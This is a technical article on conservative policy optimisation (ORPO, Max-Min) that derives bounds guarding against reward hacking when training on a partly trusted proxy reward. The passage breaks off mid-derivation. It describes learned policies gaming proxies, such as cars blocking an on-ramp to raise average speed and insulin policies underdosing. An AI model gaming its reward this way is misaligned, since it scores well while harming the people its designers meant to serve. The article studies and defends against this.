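# Trade-offs between robustness and fidelity to a proxy reward in conservative policy optimisation

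## Proxy rewards and the two costs of misplaced trust

Conservative policy optimisation is a group of reinforcement learning methods for training a system on a reward function that its designers only partly trust. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designers want. Designers can seldom write it down in full or measure it during training, so they optimise a *proxy reward* instead. A conservative method restrains this optimisation, and its *conservatism parameter* is a number that sets how strong the restraint is.

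If that number overstates how far the proxy can be trusted, the system learns behaviour that scores well but serves the designers badly. If it understates this, the system stays close to its behaviour before training and misses improvements that the proxy would have correctly rewarded.

### Policies, returns and occupancy on a simulated highway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied faulty rewards in several simulators, including a highway where cars from an on-ramp merge onto a straight road. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving in which each car travels as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. A learning program drives the few remaining cars.

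Such a program repeats the same cycle in every application. It observes a *state*, selects an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state (Steier, 2026, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). On the highway, the state is the position and speed of the program's own car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and the action is an acceleration. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It either names one action or gives each possible action a probability.

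The *return* of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect over time, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that, written out step by step, comes to

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar{R}_0 + \gamma \bar{R}_1 + \gamma^2 \bar{R}_2 + \cdots\right)$$

where π is the policy, R the reward function, $\bar{R}_t$ the reward that the policy collects on average at step t (counting from 0), and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average, because the weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1. With γ = 0.9 the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081.

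The same weights give the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Suppose a car stands still on the ramp at the first and third steps and at no other. The pair "on the ramp, stay stopped" then has an occupancy of 0.1 + 0.081 = 0.181. Once the occupancy μ is known for every pair of a state s and an action a, the return follows by multiplication:

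$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Changing the reward function doesn't change μ, only the values it multiplies, so it is easy to compare one policy's results under the proxy and the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) omits the factor (1 − γ), so its occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1, which changes only their scale.

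Comparing occupancy measures also reveals differences that comparing single actions would miss. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a simulator of insulin treatment, one policy gives slightly less insulin than another at each decision, so the two look nearly alike action by action. But the small differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies' occupancy measures are far apart because they record the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there.

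### Two ways to be wrong about a proxy

The designers of the traffic system want short commutes. They might reasonably choose average speed as a proxy, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually choose proxies this way, by picturing a typical range of behaviour and finding a measure that follows their goal within it. Designers also choose proxies for convenience. Pan and colleagues mention recommender systems, whose engineers care about users' well-being but optimise click-through rates or watch time because those are easier to measure.

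Optimisation can take the system outside the range its designers considered. In an invented example, ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp each have 900 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, everyone slows to 18 metres per second, each journey takes 50 seconds and the total commute time is 550 seconds. If the ramp car stops and never merges, the other ten travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 45 seconds. The average speed over all eleven cars is then 200/11, or about 18.2 metres per second, which is higher than with merging. But the ten journeys already add up to 450 seconds, so the total commute time is worse than with merging once the eleventh car has waited more than 100 seconds, and it keeps growing while that car waits.

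Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks rewarded for average speed learned to merge while slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks, which could search a wider range of behaviour, learned to stop their cars and block the ramp.

Calling this a failure requires a standard. A *reference policy* is a known, acceptable way of behaving from which optimisation starts. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the base policy, and for the highway task they use a model of human driving. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy whose true return is below that of the reference policy. A mediocre policy that does at least as well as the reference policy therefore doesn't count. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the reference policy's behaviour. Without that condition, maximising the opposite of the true reward would count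 as hacking, although nobody would call such a reward a proxy.

A policy can therefore avoid reward hacking and still perform poorly. A program that copies the human-driver model exactly will not block ramps, but it will not shorten commutes either. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained on commute time itself does better than the human-driver model in this simulator. A method that ignores average speed completely gives up all of that improvement, including the part that average speed would have helped to find.

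Karwowski and colleagues describe the usual pattern using Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, students who want better exam marks study more at first, which raises both their knowledge and their marks. Under strong enough pressure, they may also cheat, which raises only their marks. Optimising a proxy therefore helps at first and does harm if taken further, so a method that stops too early avoids the harm but also loses some of the benefit.

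*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calls this second error over-conservatism and traces it to a method that guards against too many possible rewards at once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites earlier work, from 2003, in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good.

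Excess caution loses at most the difference in true reward between the reference policy and the best attainable one. The loss from reward hacking has no such limit unless the true reward has a lowest value. For example, a car stuck on a ramp can wait indefinitely. Reward hacking is also easier to notice, because stranded drivers will eventually complain, but nobody complains that a less cautious policy would have shortened their commute. An engineer who reacts only to visible failures will therefore probably become too cautious.

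### A penalty or an adversary

One family of remedies penalises departures from the reference policy. The program maximises its proxy return minus a weighted measure of how far its behaviour has moved from that policy. On the highway, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a policy that does so is far from the reference and incurs a large penalty, even if nobody has specified why stopping is bad. This approach assumes that the proxy is most likely to mislead in situations that the reference policy rarely enters, because the designers did not have those situations in mind when they chose the proxy.

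The other family replaces the single proxy with an *uncertainty set* of reward functions, any of which might be the true one. A policy's *worst-case return* is its lowest return over the set, and training aims to maximise it. This is like playing against an adversary who sees the chosen policy and then picks the reward that gives it the lowest return. Liu and colleagues use the set of rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy in the reference policy's behaviour. Many of those rewards score ordinary traffic much as average speed does, but score a car parked on a ramp differently. If a policy blocks ramps, the adversary picks a reward that penalises blocking severely.

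Writers use "conservative" and "pessimistic" for both families. Cohen and Hutter come closest to separating the words. They use "pessimism" for the method of planning for the worst among the credible models of the world, and "conservatism" for the cautious behaviour that results. Most authors don't make this distinction. Much of the vocabulary comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a conservative estimate lies below a policy's true value. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022), a pessimistic estimate also lies below the true value, and the learner picks the policy with the highest such estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses both words in one section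 heading.

Both families produce underestimates. A sufficiently large penalty turns an optimistic figure into an underestimate, and so does taking the lowest return over a set that contains the truth. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses a penalty, which reverses the sign of the bonus that exploring programs often receive for trying unfamiliar things. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) also links the two families by connecting a broad class of penalties to adversaries who choose the reward.

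The borrowed terms obscure one difference. Offline methods guard against gaps in the data, which more data can fill. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their problem is a misspecified reward, and more driving data would not make average speed equivalent to commute time.

### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

A penalty needs a measure of distance between two policies. Two are common, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence. Write p for the new policy's share of time in some situation and q for the reference policy's share. Then

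$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum p \,\ln\frac{p}{q}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(p-q)^2}{q}$$

where each sum runs over all the situations.

Suppose there are only two states, "stopped on the ramp" and "moving". The reference policy spends 1% of its time stopped and the new policy spends 50%. The KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), which is 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61. The chi-squared divergence is 0.49²/0.01 + 0.49²/0.99, which is 24.01 + 0.24, or about 24.3. Some formulas use the square root of chi-squared, written D, which here is about 4.9. The table gives the same calculation for reference policies that spend more or less time stopped, with the new policy still at 50%.

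| Reference policy's share of time stopped | KL | Chi-squared | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 249.3 | 15.8 |

Each time stopping becomes ten times rarer under the reference policy, KL rises by a little over 1, while chi-squared grows roughly tenfold. This happens because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio p/q over the new policy's behaviour, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the middle row, the ratio for stopping is 50, but its logarithm is only 3.9. If the reference policy never stops, both divergences are infinite.

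Neither measure is symmetric. If the reference policy spends half its time stopped and the new policy only 1%, chi-squared is 0.96, compared with 24.3 when the two are swapped. The penalty is therefore much larger for adopting behaviour that is rare under the reference policy than for dropping behaviour that is common under it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence because it discourages strange behaviour more strongly. But a divergence measures how unusual a behaviour is, not whether it is good. A rare manoeuvre that shortened everyone's commute would incur the same penalty as an equally rare one that blocked a ramp. A heavier penalty on unusual behaviour therefore lowers the risk of the first error but raises the risk of the second.

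### A setting that is also a claim

Liu and colleagues describe their parameter r as a hyperparameter, a value that an engineer sets before training. Small values favour *robustness*, meaning good results even if the true reward is an unfavourable member of the uncertainty set. Large values favour *proxy fidelity*, meaning the policy follows the proxy closely. An engineer can try different values and observe the results.

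But r also represents the actual correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. An engineer who sets it to 0.9 asserts that average speed and short commutes are that strongly correlated when people drive. The method's protection depends on the true reward being in the uncertainty set. If the actual correlation is 0.3, the true reward lies outside the set, and a high worst-case return over the set no longer gives any assurance about commutes. An engineer who sets r to 0.3 when the actual correlation is 0.9 is equally wrong, but the likely result is that the policy improves less than it could have.

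When the percentage parameter of Cohen and Hutter's agent is set to 95%, the agent takes the most probable world-models that together make up 95% of its belief and plans for the worst of them. The agent's guarantees assume that the true environment was among the candidate models from the start. If it was not, raising the percentage only adds more wrong models.

Trying several penalty weights and keeping the one that works best does not avoid the problem, because the engineer still needs a way to compare them. Comparing them by proxy reward will tend to favour the weight that restrains the program least, and the true reward is not available for the comparison, which is why the engineer needed a proxy in the first place.

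A claim about correlation can easily fail in a new setting, as the highway example shows. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlates positively with the true reward under their model of human driving. Pan and colleagues, who replaced commute time with average speed in the same merging scenario, found a negative correlation across whole runs of their own learned policies. The results do not contradict each other, because the measurements differ in more than the choice of policy, but an engineer who applied the first correlation to the second setting would have had the wrong sign.

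## The correlation between proxy and true reward as a penalty weight

Average speed can track short commutes under one policy and not under another, so a figure for their correlation has to name the policy behind it. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy. In the definition they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, a reward function $\tilde{R}$ is an *r-correlated proxy* for the true reward R if

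$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right]=r>0$$

The numerator of each fraction is the reward for one state-action pair minus the reference policy's return, which is its average reward. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy, removes the units, so that rewards in metres per second and minutes of delay can be compared. The product of the two fractions is positive when both rewards are above average or both are below. The expectation averages these products, weighting each pair by the share of time the reference policy spends in it. The result is the Pearson correlation, which the definition requires to be positive.

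An invented version of the highway shows the effect of the weighting.

| Situation | Share of the reference policy's time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Slow merging | 50% | −1 | −1 |
| Blocked ramp | 1% | 1 | −6 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true reward has mean −0.07 and standard deviation 1.16, and their correlation is 0.80. The two rewards differ only when human drivers block the ramp. If that never happened, the correlation would be exactly 1, however much a blocked ramp lowered the true reward.

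Laidlaw and colleagues accept this deliberately, because in realistic reward hacking the proxy can have very large errors in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. A definition that required agreement there would exclude most of the proxies people use. The restriction also lets the definition cover rewards learned from data. Suppose an engineer fits a reward model to ratings of the reference policy's behaviour, and its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. Then r is at least 1 − ε, so an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

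### From a correlation to a lower bound

Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues turns r into a statement about the true reward. Write G for a policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma_R$. Write m for the *normalised proxy gain*, the corresponding gain in proxy return in units of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$. For every policy that stays out of state-action pairs the reference policy never visits,

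$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;D\right)$$

where D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The proof is short, and it explains where the chi-squared divergence comes from. Let $\tilde{Z}$ and Z be the standardised proxy and true reward, that is, the two fractions in the definition. Let e = $\tilde{Z}$ − rZ be the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the reference policy e averages zero. Its variance there is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r², because $\tilde{Z}$ and Z each have variance 1 and their covariance is r. Under a new policy π, e averages m − rG. The theorem therefore amounts to a limit on how much this average can rise when the occupancy changes:

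$$m-rG=\sum_{s,a}\left(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}}\right)e=\sum_{s,a}\left(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\;e\right)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products cannot exceed the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here those square roots are $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and D. So m − rG is at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,D$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

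The same variance limits how wrong the proxy can be in any one state-action pair. If the reference policy spends a share q of its time in a pair, e cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/q}$ there. With r = 0.8, the limit is 6 standard deviations for a pair that takes up 1% of the time and 60 for one that takes up 0.01%. As a policy moves into rarer pairs, the possible errors get larger and D grows accordingly.

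Suppose one policy on the invented highway smooths the merging, spending 90% of its time in free-flowing traffic and 10% in slow merging. Another blocks the ramp half the time and spends the rest in free-flowing traffic.

| Policy | m | D | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother merging | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Ramp blocking | 1.00 | 4.95 | −2.44 | −2.10 |

Ramp blocking has the higher proxy return, but the bound guarantees it a smaller gain. Both guaranteed gains are smaller than the actual ones. Liu and colleagues later obtained a tighter bound by solving for the worst reward that the correlation allows.

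### The objective and its weight

Nobody can maximise G directly, but apart from r the right-hand side of the bound contains nothing about the true reward. Multiplying it by the positive constant $r\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and dropping the reference policy's proxy return, which is the same whatever policy the program learns, leaves the objective

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde{R})-\lambda D,\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

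Laidlaw and colleagues call their method for training on this objective *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO). The factor $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ puts the penalty in the proxy's units, so doubling every proxy reward requires doubling λ.

| r | λ divided by $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ | Largest possible guaranteed gain per unit of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
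| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.87 |

The weight hardly changes between correlations of 0.1 and 0.5, but it falls by two thirds between 0.9 and 0.99. Slightly overestimating the correlation therefore removes much more protection when the proxy is good than when it is poor. At r = 1 the penalty disappears, and only the ban on pairs that the reference policy never visits remains.

The factor 1/r in the theorem seems to favour weak proxies, since dividing by a small number makes a positive bound larger. It is there because, if the true reward alone explained a proxy gain of m, the true gain would have to be m/r. But a weak proxy also leaves more room for error, and this effect is stronger. In Lemma A.2, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again to show that m never exceeds D. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most

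$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\;D$$

which gives the last column of the table. As r approaches zero, this factor shrinks towards r/2. (The text of the paper twice describes the bound as decreasing in r, but the formula shows the opposite.)

The bound also rises with r for any fixed policy. Smoother merging has a guaranteed gain of 0.39 at a correlation of 0.8. With the same m and D, it would be 0.06 at 0.3 and −0.16 at 0.1. An engineer who understates r therefore still has a valid guarantee, though a weaker one.

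### Avoiding reward hacking without guaranteeing improvement

The reference policy has m = 0 and D = 0, so its bound is zero. A policy that maximises the bound therefore has a bound of at least zero, so its true return cannot be below the reference policy's. This rules out reward hacking, provided that the engineer has not overstated r and that training finds a policy with a bound of zero or more. The engineer can estimate m and D without the true reward, and so can check whether the bound is above zero. If it is, and r is not overstated, the true return has improved.

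The best available bound may be exactly zero, however. Theorem A.3 of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a decision problem in which some policy improves both rewards and yet no policy has a bound above zero. With r = 1/2 their construction becomes very simple, and highway labels make it easier to follow. Three situations take up a third of the reference policy's time each:

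- prompt merging, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1
- late merging, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0
- roadworks, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1

The program can replace late merges with prompt ones but cannot affect roadworks. If it always merges promptly, the true return rises from 0 to 2/3 and the proxy return from 0 to 1/3. In standardised units, G is 0.82 and m is 0.41. But D is 0.82, so the penalty is 0.87 × 0.82 = 0.71, which is more than the proxy gain. Merging promptly only a little more often doesn't help, because it reduces m and D in the same proportion. The ORPO objective is therefore highest at the reference policy, even though prompt merging would raise both the proxy return and the true return.

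Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r, however low, there is a problem in which the bound can be positive and maximising it produces the best policy for the true reward. In their example, the proxy and true rewards disagree only in situations the policy cannot influence. So r alone does not determine how much improvement is available, because it averages errors that could mislead the policy together with errors that could not. Their evidence that the bound is often positive in practice comes from experiments, in which ORPO often beat the reference policy.

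### Why penalising actions is not enough

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy assign to each action in the states the new policy reaches. Theorem A.5 covers every such penalty based on an f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, with any increasing scaling. For each of these penalties and each correlation r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised proxy return but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

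In their construction with r = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the program spends 75% of its time in states where the two rewards agree and its actions change nothing. It divides the other 25% between a good state, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and a bad state, where these values are reversed. It can move from the good state to the bad one but never back. The reference policy makes this move with 1% probability at each step, and the new policy with 2%.

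The two policies' action probabilities are almost the same, but the good state's share of that 25% drops from a half to a third. The proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount. The KL penalty on actions is only 0.0003, so its weight would have to exceed 250 to cancel the gain. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the weight would have to exceed 2,500. No single weight is large enough for every environment. But the distance D between the occupancy measures is 0.17 in the original case, so ORPO's penalty is about 0.15, which is more than the gain in proxy return.

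The insulin simulator shows the same mechanism in a realistic setting. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so slightly smaller doses raise the proxy return while the harm builds up. A penalty on occupancy responds to the resulting glucose levels. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with this simulator, penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy.

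For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one response, the two penalties coincide because there are no later states in which small differences could accumulate. The KL versions still do if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This condition no longer holds when user replies and the results of software tools introduce randomness. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expected the two penalties to diverge once developers trained models on longer conversations and tool use.

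### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

An engineer can read action probabilities directly from a policy network. Occupancy also depends on how the environment responds, and in a large environment nobody can calculate it exactly. ORPO needs it because differentiating the objective leads to an adjusted reward for each state-action pair:

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde{R}(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{D}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right)$$

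The ramp-blocking policy spends 50 times as much of its time at a blocked ramp as the reference policy. With D = 4.95 and λ = 0.60, the deduction for blocking is 5.9, so its reward falls from 1 to −4.9, while the reward for free-flowing traffic barely changes. Further training on R′ therefore steers the program away from blocking the ramp.

To estimate the ratio, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network, the *discriminator*, to tell whether a state-action pair came from the current policy or from the reference policy. With the standard loss for such a task, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = ln(μ_π/μ_ref). Its exponential is the ratio, and the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the current policy's own state-action pairs is the chi-squared divergence. Each round of training has the following steps:

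1. Run both policies and record the state-action pairs they visit.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
3. Estimate the divergence and replace the proxy rewards with R′.
4. Update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm.

In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact logarithm of the ratio and found a close match. Small errors can still matter, because an output that is too low by 1 understates the ratio by a factor of 2.7. The records from the reference policy also contain the fewest examples of situations where the ratio is largest. To keep training stable, the researchers clipped the penalty to a fixed range and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped the training, but making the range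 ten times wider or narrower had little effect. Clipping makes the penalty slightly different from the one in the theorem, so the guarantee holds only approximately for a policy trained this way.

### Two earlier definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

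This changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 1/2, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random attic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if all randomised policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not relax this requirement.

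A designer would therefore have to know the correct ranking of every possible behaviour, or limit the system to a finite list of policies, for which useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They conclude that engineers must prevent reward hacking by restricting either the available policies or the optimisation. ORPO's penalty restricts the optimisation.

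The definition based on correlation is less strict. If the reference policy cleans each of the three rooms with probability 1/2, the proxy for the attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Any plan that maximises this proxy cleans at least two rooms, compared with 1.5 on average under the reference policy, so no reward hacking occurs. A proxy for the attic alone has a correlation of 0.58. Maximising it may leave the other two rooms dirty, and its lower correlation requires a heavier penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the correlation-based definition and also describes it as the less strict of the two.

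Another approach assumes that the proxy's error is at most c for every state-action pair. The true and proxy returns of any policy then differ by at most c, so the policy that maximises the proxy has a true return at most 2c below that of the best policy. This guarantee needs no reference policy, but c has to cover the worst situation that any policy could reach, including those that nobody has thought of. On the invented highway, the blocked ramp means that c must be at least 7, which gives a bound of 14. The bound is useless because all true returns there lie between −6 and 1, so no policy can fall more than 7 below the best.

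*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) lets an adversary choose any reward within a fixed radius α of the proxy in each state, and proves that planning for the worst choice is equivalent to subtracting a penalty of α‖π_s‖. Here ‖π_s‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities in state s. With two actions, it is 1 if the policy always chooses the same one and 0.71 if it chooses each half the time. The penalty therefore encourages a policy to spread its choices, but it does not compare the policy with behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. If the radius is the same in every state, a car that always merges and a car that always stops on the ramp incur the same penalty.

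## Optimising against the worst reward that the correlation allows

ORPO's bound covers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, but it usually leaves some slack. It assumes that the proxy's errors hurt the policy as much as their variance permits, and such errors would usually give a correlation other than r. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) remove the slack by finding the worst reward that has correlation r. They call the method Max-Min because it maximises the policy's minimum return over the rewards with that correlation.

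### Finding the worst reward

The uncertainty set contains every reward function Z that satisfies three conditions under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Z]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Z^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Z\tilde{Z}]=r$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, and $\tilde{Z}$ is the standardised proxy. Liu and colleagues allow any fixed mean and standard deviation for the true reward. Changing them shifts and rescales every policy's worst-case return in the same way, so the policies keep the same ranking. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a policy's return is its gain G over the reference policy.

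The conditions limit the total error the adversary can introduce, so a large error in one place leaves less variance for errors elsewhere. In the method of Derman and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary could lower the reward in every state at once.

One obstacle remains. The conditions are averages over the reference policy's behaviour, but the return is an average over the new policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues convert one into the other with a change of measure. They define the ratio L = μ_π/μ_ref for each state-action pair, and the return becomes

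$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Z]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L\,Z]$$

On the invented highway, the policy that smooths merging spends 90% of its time in free-flowing traffic, compared with 49% for the reference policy, so L is 1.84 for free-flowing traffic. L is 0.2 for slow merging and 0 for a blocked ramp. L always averages 1 under the reference policy, so L − 1 describes the change in behaviour, and its mean square is D².

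Liu and colleagues solve for the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. Their proof that the solution is correct uses a geometric description of the set, which also offers a shorter route to the answer. Split both the reward and the change in behaviour into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

$$Z=r\tilde{Z}+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;W,\qquad\qquad L-1=m\tilde{Z}+U$$

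The correlation determines the first part of the reward, and the adversary controls only W, which can be any function with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy. U is the part of the change in behaviour that is not proportional to the standardised proxy. Its mean square is D² − m², because the two parts are uncorrelated. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$G=r\,m+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U\,W]$$

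By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average cannot fall below $-\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$. The adversary reaches that value by making W proportional to −U, so the worst reward for the policy is

$$Z^*=r\tilde{Z}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-m\tilde{Z}}{\sqrt{D^2-m^2}}$$

It lowers the reward wherever the policy has increased its visits by more than the proxy accounts for, and raises it wherever the increase is smaller than that. Substituting it gives the Max-Min objective:

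$$\text{maximise}\quad r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$$

The set of rewards is not convex, because the variance condition admits only the surface of a sphere. A search over such a set can stop at a point that is not the true minimum. Liu and colleagues rule this out by observing that the return is linear in the reward, and a linear function on a sphere has one minimum, one maximum and no other stationary points.

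Their Theorem 1 follows at once. If the true reward is in the set, it cannot treat the policy worse than the worst member does. So for every policy that stays out of state-action pairs the reference policy never visits,

$$G\;\ge\;r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$$

The invented highway has only three situations, so the adversary has just two reward functions to choose from. These are the only ones with the true reward's mean and standard deviation and a correlation of 0.80 with average speed.

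| Situation | True reward | The other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 1 | 0.72 |
| Slow merging | −1 | −1 |
| Blocked ramp | −6 | 7.72 |

Against the ramp-blocking policy, the adversary picks the true reward, so the worst-case gain equals the actual gain of −2.10. Against smoother merging, it picks the other reward, which favours blocking the ramp. The guaranteed gain is then 0.53, which is below the actual gain of 0.75 but above the 0.39 that ORPO's bound gave for the same policy.

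Liu and colleagues mention training on the average of many sampled rewards, instead of the worst one, as a possible alternative. For an unrestricted set, this would remove the protection. Ramp blocking gains −2.10 under one of the two rewards and 3.70 under the other, so its average of 0.80 would beat the 0.64 average for smoother merging. In general, if W is allowed, so is −W. When both are equally likely, their effects cancel and the average gain is rm, so maximising it means maximising the proxy.

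### How r changes the penalty

Dividing the objective by r, which does not change the best policy, puts it in the form of a proxy return minus a penalty:

$$m-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\;\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$$

The table compares the resulting penalty ratio with ORPO's weight. The last two columns show the largest gain each method can guarantee per unit of D, which occurs when m equals D.

| r | Max-Min penalty ratio | ORPO weight, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ | Largest guarantee, Max-Min | Largest guarantee, ORPO |
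|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.18 | 0.954 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.866 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.714 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.436 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Suppose a change in policy adds 1 to $\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$. The change is worthwhile at r = 0.1 only if it raises m by more than 9.95, while at r = 0.9 an increase of 0.49 is enough. When r is small, the program therefore gains robustness by rejecting most changes that would give the adversary something to exploit, and when r is large, it can follow the proxy closely.

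The penalty ratio falls by a factor of 20 between r = 0.1 and r = 0.9, while ORPO's weight falls by little more than half. But the two numbers multiply different quantities. ORPO penalises the whole distance D, while Max-Min penalises only the part of the change that is not proportional to the standardised proxy, so it gives a policy with m = D no penalty at any r.

The set fixes the correlation at exactly r, not at r or more. For a policy whose proxy return is at least that of the reference policy, the worst-case return rises with r, so understating r is as safe as it is with ORPO. Liu and colleagues point out that the worst-case return need not rise with r for a policy with a lower proxy return. If m = −D, for example, the worst-case gain is −rD, which falls as r increases. Such policies matter little in training, since the objective is never positive for them.

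### The objective as an angle

The formula has three further consequences that Liu and colleagues do not draw, although each takes only a few lines to derive.

A correlation can be read as the cosine of an angle. Picture each standardised reward as an arrow with one coordinate for every state-action pair, weighted by the reference policy's time there. Two rewards with correlation 1 point the same way, and two uncorrelated rewards are at right angles. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so that r = cos φ. The change in behaviour L − 1 is also an arrow, with length D. Let ψ be its angle to the proxy, so that m = D cos ψ. Substituting both into the objective gives

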